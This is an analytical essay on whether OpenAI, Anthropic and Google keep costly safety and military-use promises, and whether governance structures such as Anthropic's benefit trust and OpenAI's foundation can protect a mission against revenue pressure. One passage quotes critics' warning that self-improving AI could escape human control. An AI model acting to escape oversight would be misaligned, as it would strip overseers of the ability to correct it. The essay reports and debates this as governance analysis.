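OpenAI can fairly reply that it had used nearly the same short sentence in public since 2018, when it published a charter that also contains commitments about safety, so it may only have updated the filing to match. But the timing supports a less charitable reading, that OpenAI changed the old sentence because it was no longer true. OpenAI had just reorganised so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and a company that owes its shareholders a return could hardly keep describing itself as free from the need to produce one.

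The missing computing power is much better evidence than the removal of the word "safely" that OpenAI cares less about safety. Nothing the company did depended on that word, so removing it isn't proof.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic's early supporters disagree about what it told them. Several people who followed the company closely, including Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, said they had understood from its leaders that it would not advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI available. They understood that it would stay close enough to the frontier to keep its safety research relevant, without pushing its rivals to move faster.

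Anthropic never published such a promise. The closest it came was in its 2023 essay on AI safety, where it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it had waited to release Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

Anthropic was telling investors something different at about the same time. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company also predicted in the document that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version beat rival models on most common tests. People who remembered an earlier assurance from the company objected, but it carried on.

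Nobody recorded the assurance in public, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic broke a promise or its listeners inferred more than its leaders said. If Anthropic made the promise, keeping it would have been extremely expensive, because customers pay most for the best model.

### The promise to pause

The pause commitment was public and much more precise. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or release of the model until they were.

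The policy changed Anthropic's behavior at least once. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with little training make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards of the policy's next safety level before releasing the model. These safeguards cost money and annoyed some users, but they didn't delay the company for long.

By 2025 Anthropic's policy also allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger.

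In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed the unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that one company might need state help to provide some of the highest-level safeguards, such as security against a determined government. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

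Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new text as a promise to keep pace with rivals even when a release might be unsafe. Anthropic still commits to holding back if it is in the lead, but he noted that it could change its mind about that too. He also argued that a company must prepare in advance to be able to stop, and is unlikely to do so without a firm commitment to stopping.

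Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, doubts that the old policy was worth much. She thinks that Anthropic concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected the ordinary harm its products already do, and that it has now dropped a "veneer of safety". On her view the policy was a marketing device, but it did lead to the safeguards of May 2025.

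Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a pause that only kept revenue level for those three months would have cost it that much. Customers who left for a better model might not have come back. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two weeks after raising $30 billion from investors, who were paying for rapid growth.

### Weapons and surveillance

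In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published a set of principles in which it pledged not to pursue weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms.

Google gave up little revenue by leaving Maven. The contract was worth perhaps $15 million, and although Google's managers hoped it would lead to work worth $250 million a year, the company's annual revenue was $137 billion. That October Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so its chances of winning were probably poor.

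Google removed its list of forbidden AI products in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They promised to follow international law and human rights principles, a much looser limit than a list of forbidden products. By then Google was competing hard for government cloud contracts, and Microsoft and Amazon had never made a comparable pledge.

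According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 therefore defended a narrower limit than a full ban. It had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the US military was already using Claude.

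When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the government told its agencies to stop using Claude. The Defense Department also named the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage or disrupt government systems. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

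Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for the company. She wrote that the government had no real reason to expect sabotage and had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures in her case, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported.

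The other case went the opposite way in September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) rests on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Katsas concluded that the department could not be certain Claude would work when needed. He rejected the free speech argument because, in his view, the department had acted on a refused contract term and not on Anthropic's opinions.

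This reasoning could affect other promises. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, its customers will always be slightly unsure what the model will do, and the court accepted that a government customer may treat that uncertainty as a security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch since 2018.

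Anthropic's refusal looked expensive at the time. The contract was small, about $100 million a year if the Pentagon had spent all of it. But Pentagon contractors might also have to drop Claude, and in March Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

Growth elsewhere has more than made up for any loss so far, but Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nolan reports a related warning that some customers might demand extra contract protections however the litigation ends.

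Anthropic accepted a serious risk to its revenue here, but it did not give up its main source of income, and the public's reaction brought it new customers.

### The critics' case

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

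More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, known for his work on contracts that cannot cover every situation, and Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the development of very powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to speed AI up, also signed (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic is inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do. Some signers also compete with Anthropic or have worked for its rivals.

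Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its most important safety pledge while raising money from investors who wanted speed. It is unfair to say the company did so quietly, since it published the new policy with its reasons and Kaplan gave an interview about it.

The statement's organisers say they singled out Anthropic, although all the leading developers are trying to build self-improving AI, because it is the only one that presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation commercially. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes this as a disconnect between branding and conduct. That is a reasonable ground for holding Anthropic to a higher standard, but a reader could easily take the statement to mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

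Investors seem not to have minded. The flotation raised a record sum at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### The case that one company cannot do it alone

Anthropic and Google both say that giving up a capability or a market achieves little if rivals carry on. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, about 5% in total. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4%. But its customers and investors will probably go to the other four, which can then move faster. If that raises the chance for each to 1.2%, the total is 4.8%. The company has given up its business to reduce the total by 0.2 percentage points, and it can no longer do safety research on the best models. A law that stopped all five would remove the whole 5%.

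The effect of one company stopping depends on how much the others speed up, which nobody has measured. If the leader stops, rivals might slow down, since they often hurry to catch the leader. Stopping might also alarm governments into acting. OpenAI's rapid deal with the Pentagon is some evidence for the companies' argument, because it shows how quickly a competitor can take a customer that another company has refused.

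A more awkward problem with this defence is that Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and it promised to pause knowing that they might not follow. A promise to act alone is useful only if the company keeps it when others don't join in. BP could have made a similar defence in 2020 by arguing that other producers would sell the oil it left in the ground.

Anthropic says it hoped to persuade other developers to adopt similar policies. This worked to some extent. OpenAI published one within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so the following spring. But in April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Each company's exception makes it easier for the others to use theirs.

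If unilateral promises don't last, the companies should want laws that bind everyone, and they say they do. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a single national standard in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), and defended his company's support for a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

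Anthropic will do little of this on its own. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but thinks the other measures are useful only if the whole industry adopts them. That is consistent with its argument, but it means the company bears hardly any of the burden until a law passes.

Supporting rules in general commits a company to little, so its position on particular bills is more informative. OpenAI has done poorly by this test. It opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", two years after he had recommended licences. Anthropic's record is better but mixed. It asked for changes that weakened the 2024 bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

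### Cheap promises and expensive ones

| Commitment | Made | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no need for a financial return | 2015 | Very high | Dropped from the filing for 2024 |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for safety | 2023 | High, because chips were scarce | Not kept, according to former staff |
| OpenAI: ads only as a last resort | 2024 | Moderate, about 4% of revenue | Ads since February 2026 |
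| Anthropic: not pushing the frontier (disputed) | Before 2024 | Very high | Not kept, if it was a promise |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 2023 | Very high | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Google: no AI for weapons | 2018 | Low at first, then rising | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: no ads in Claude | 2026 | Low | Kept so far |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | 2025 | Looked high, has been low so far | Kept so far |

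The companies abandoned all four promises that were expensive to keep, if the disputed one counts. Google kept its pledge for more than six years, then dropped it when defence work became more attractive. Anthropic kept its military limits in February 2026, when it could not have known that its revenue would grow so fast. If only the expected cost matters, that was an expensive promise to keep. But its sales were multiplying, so it could afford to lose a customer more easily than in a year without growth.

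Eight commitments by three companies are far too few to reliably estimate how often AI developers keep their promises, and they are not a fair sample. Journalists write about broken promises more than kept ones, so the list probably leaves out many small promises that the companies honoured. The cost estimates also rely partly on hindsight, since a promise can seem expensive because the company broke it. Only the advertising and military cases have figures to check those estimates against.

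The two promises that Anthropic has kept are also recent. It published its promise about ads ten months ago and refused the Pentagon in the same month. It withdrew its promise to pause after 29 months.

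## Can a company's legal structure protect its mission from its revenue?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. A legal structure can make such changes harder by requiring the agreement of people who gain nothing from them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have structures like this, and a few older companies tried similar ones.

### Etsy, a mission without legal protection

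Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had no legal protection for its mission when it went public in 2015. It was a certified B Corp, meaning the nonprofit B Lab had approved its social and environmental conduct. But each share carried one vote, so investors who wanted more profit could eventually replace the directors.

Etsy lost about $30 million in 2016. In May 2017 a hedge fund called black-and-white Capital announced that it owned about 2% of the company and criticised its spending. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, the same day. Within two months Etsy had cut more than a fifth of its staff, including the team in charge of its social and environmental work. It also let its B Corp certification lapse rather than become a public benefit corporation, which it had to do to stay certified. That change would have needed the approval of two thirds of the shares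 at the time.

Etsy's revenue rose from $441 million in 2017 to $818 million in 2019. The company kept part of its mission, and from 2019 it paid to offset the carbon emissions of its deliveries. Etsy was losing money before the layoffs and might have cut staff without pressure from a hedge fund, so that pressure explains only part of what happened. But the social programmes went first, and nobody had the legal power to keep them.

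### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Becoming a public benefit corporation would have given Etsy's directors a legal defense for resisting shareholder pressure, but no added motive to resist it. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. If shareholders sue because the directors gave up some profit, the directors can answer that the law required them to consider more than profit.

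The law protects directors just as well when they choose profit over the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), explains that judges apply the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million. Someone injured by a company's product can sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to consider that harm.

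Anthropic's flotation made it far easier for investors to qualify to bring a case. At the valuation it announced in May, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion. At the flotation price of $83 that Anthropic (2026) announced, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A few worried investors could now sue, though they would probably lose.

The *Harvard Law Review* article found very little public litigation over directors' duty to a company's purpose. It also reports that some scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already lets directors of ordinary companies consider other people's interests. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to give up public benefit status by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter requires more.

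When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that public benefit corporation status lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply that accountability. It has five seats. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve renewable one-year terms, and choose their own successors. The current chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

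The trust holds a special share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Several other groups hold different kinds of share.

| Who | What their shares let them decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, voting as a group | 50.1% of the general vote, and so the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, which matters only if the founders disagree |
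| Employees | A few limited matters, including a possible vote on one of the trust's four directors |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The employees' vote could decide who controls the board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four seats is a "designated" seat. If the trust picks somebody for it, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to the employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore freely choose three directors, and the founders can choose three. If the two groups disagreed, employees who own shares in the company could decide who becomes the seventh.

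The trust's majority on the board has also lapsed. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written before the flotation, notes that one of these directors, Jay Kreps, resigned a few weeks later, in May. His seat was still empty in late October, so the trust's choices made up half of the board. Under the charter in force before the flotation, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

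Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. The trust must receive advance notice of some decisions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, presumably so that its directors can object. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

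It is unclear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a profitable but dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who found no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus to refer such a question to the board. Frazier also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### How others can overrule the trust

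Anthropic deliberately gave shareholders a way around its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that, as a "failsafe", a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

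Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' power lasts as long as at least three of them remain in the group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculated that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep this power. The trust's power will continue after the founders' power lapses.

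For now, Anthropic's mission depends mainly on its founders. Founders who control a majority of votes can pursue unprofitable projects even if investors object, but those projects need not serve the company's mission. Mark Zuckerberg used his votes to keep spending on the metaverse. Larry Page and Sergey Brin still control just over half of the votes at Google, but the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

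### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It owned 26% of OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation, but it can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reported that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

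Its main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, who studies nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

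OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Nobody outside the company knows of a case in which the committee overruled that decision.

In an abstract posted by LexBlog, the legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that OpenAI has used the public benefit corporation backwards. The law was written for businesses that want to add a public purpose, so it protects directors who depart from profit, but at OpenAI, which began with a public purpose, it protects directors who depart from that purpose. Goldblatt also doubts that power over formal decisions, such as releases, can counter commercial pressure that builds gradually between those decisions.

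OpenAI had wanted to weaken the nonprofit much further, and in December 2024 it proposed leaving it with a minority stake and no control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, reported that SoftBank had the right to halve its $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not finish reorganising by the end of the year. The attorneys general's demands could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion. OpenAI reorganised in time, with the nonprofit still in control, and SoftBank paid in full.

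### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors owed no duty to investors, and nobody could legally overrule them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied the computers it ran on. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. All but one of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

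The staff had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could expect about $2.8 million. During the crisis, investors considered pulling out of the sale and valuing their stakes at zero.

Money may not have been the only reason for the revolt. The directors barely explained their decision, and many employees trusted Altman more than a board they hardly knew. An outside review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, but other accounts say safety played a part. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a board stops a dangerous product and explains why, though it is strong evidence that a board cannot use its legal power for long if the staff can move elsewhere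 together.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers $110 for shares that trade at $100, and plans to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder who would give up $50 to prevent the pollution refuses the offer if her decision alone settles the matter. But if her share has only a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, refusing is worth half a cent to her and costs $10, so she sells. Enough other shareholders do the same for the bid to succeed, even if most of them would have preferred a clean company. Boards that fear such a bid start to pollute before anyone makes one.

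A bidder could not take over Anthropic by buying its public shares, because all of them together carry less than half of the votes. The *Harvard Law Review* article argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people. Its concern is "superstakeholders", the employees and technology suppliers who own shares and also provide something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder can only sell, but skilled staff can resign together, and a supplier can withhold computing power.

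Suppliers' stakes in Anthropic have grown since the article came out. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the flotation. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. None of these shares carry a general vote, but contracts can also give a supplier influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner says there is no sign that a supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

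The best reply to the article is that employees and partners do not always push towards profit. Google's staff made it leave Project Maven in 2018. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, although Amazon and Google, which both sell to the US government, had large stakes in it. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its stated mission, and some might resign if it abandoned that mission. The threat of resignations could protect the mission for as long as the staff believed in it.

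This reply weakens the claim that drift is inevitable, but it implies that legal structure deserves little credit for preventing it. Goldblatt makes the same point about the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic resisted the government, while OpenAI, which had more elaborate legal protections, did not visibly do so. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's founders did not yet have their special share, so it cannot explain the company's refusal.

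The article suggests tying part of employees' pay to safety results, though it concedes that these are hard to measure. It also discusses low-interest loans that turn into shares if a company abandons its mission. A company that borrows 100 at 2% when the market rate is 5% saves 3 a year, but if it breaks its commitment, the lenders become part-owners and everyone else's shares are worth less. The article's main concern was that a private company might not reach enough investors willing to accept 2%. Anthropic can now sell to the public, so it could test whether there are enough.

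### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has much more experience with foundations that control businesses, including Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, and the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that such companies survive longer than others, borrow less, and change their managers less often. In an earlier study of listed Danish companies, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those controlled by foundations performed no worse financially than the rest.

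Selection may explain some of this, since a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a company that is already doing well. The studies are also better evidence about whether a business lasts than about whether it makes sacrifices for its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's mission is closely aligned with investors' interests. The foundation gave away roughly $1.4 billion in 2024, mostly for research and health, and can give more when the company earns more.

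The clearest recent use of a foundation's power over a company was to make the company compete harder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of the votes. In 2025, after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded faster change on the board. The chair and six other directors left that November, and the foundation's own chair took over.

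Carlsberg is a better example of a company giving up a commercial advantage for its mission. Its founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set up a laboratory and a foundation in the 1870s, with a rule that the laboratory must not keep important results secret. In 1883 the laboratory worked out how to grow a pure strain of brewing yeast, which stopped beer from spoiling, and Carlsberg shared the method with its competitors. Jacobsen was still alive, so his own wishes may have mattered as much as the rule. But the rule was specific enough that anyone could tell whether the laboratory had broken it.

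Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation keeps some distance from the managers. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little of that distance.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies agreed to set up a separate board with more freedom than most foundations have. Most of its members chose their own successors, and it could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever ran the finances and operations.

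Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the sales that the board had tried to stop could continue.

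Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years on the board, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield had already resigned, saying the brand had lost its independence.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors cannot remove may hurt both the investors and the mission. They regard OpenAI in 2023 as a second example, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left. They think Anthropic's failsafe reduces this risk because trustees who can lose their power will avoid extreme decisions, though the failsafe also leaves them less able to protect the mission.

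There are only two cases, and the damage in the first is hard to measure. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever lost $20–26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement. But investors were also unhappy about rising costs and, in early 2022, about Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. The two decades of private settlements count in the board's favour, because Unilever may have avoided some decisions to prevent a dispute.

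### Which powers have changed a costly decision

| Power | Has anyone used it? | Effect on a costly decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' right to sue over a public benefit | Hardly ever | None known |
| Anthropic's trust: choosing directors | Yes | None known |
| Anthropic's shareholders: overruling the trust | Not as far as anyone outside knows | None |
| OpenAI's safety committee: halting a release | Not as far as anyone outside knows | None known |
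| OpenAI's nonprofit board: dismissing the chief executive | Yes, in 2023 | Reversed in four days |
| Attorneys general: supervising OpenAI's nonprofit | Yes, in 2025 | OpenAI kept nonprofit control |
| Ben & Jerry's board: protecting the social mission | Yes, in 2021 | Reversed the next year |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation: replacing directors | Yes, in 2025 | Changed the board for commercial reasons |

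The attorneys general were harder to get around than the two boards. OpenAI's staff could threaten to join Microsoft, and Unilever could work around the Ben & Jerry's board, but neither investors nor employees could replace a state official or move the charity out of the state's reach. The attorneys general also acted before the change, and could block it by withholding approval. Their agreement can still be revised, and Jesse Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it before going public.

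An unused power may still influence managers, who might delay a model without being asked if they expect the safety committee to reject it. Outsiders wouldn't hear about the delay, so they couldn't tell whether the committee was influencing managers or never objected to anything. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, and the trust did not object in public. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle some of this doubt by publishing each objection from the committee or the trust and how managers responded.
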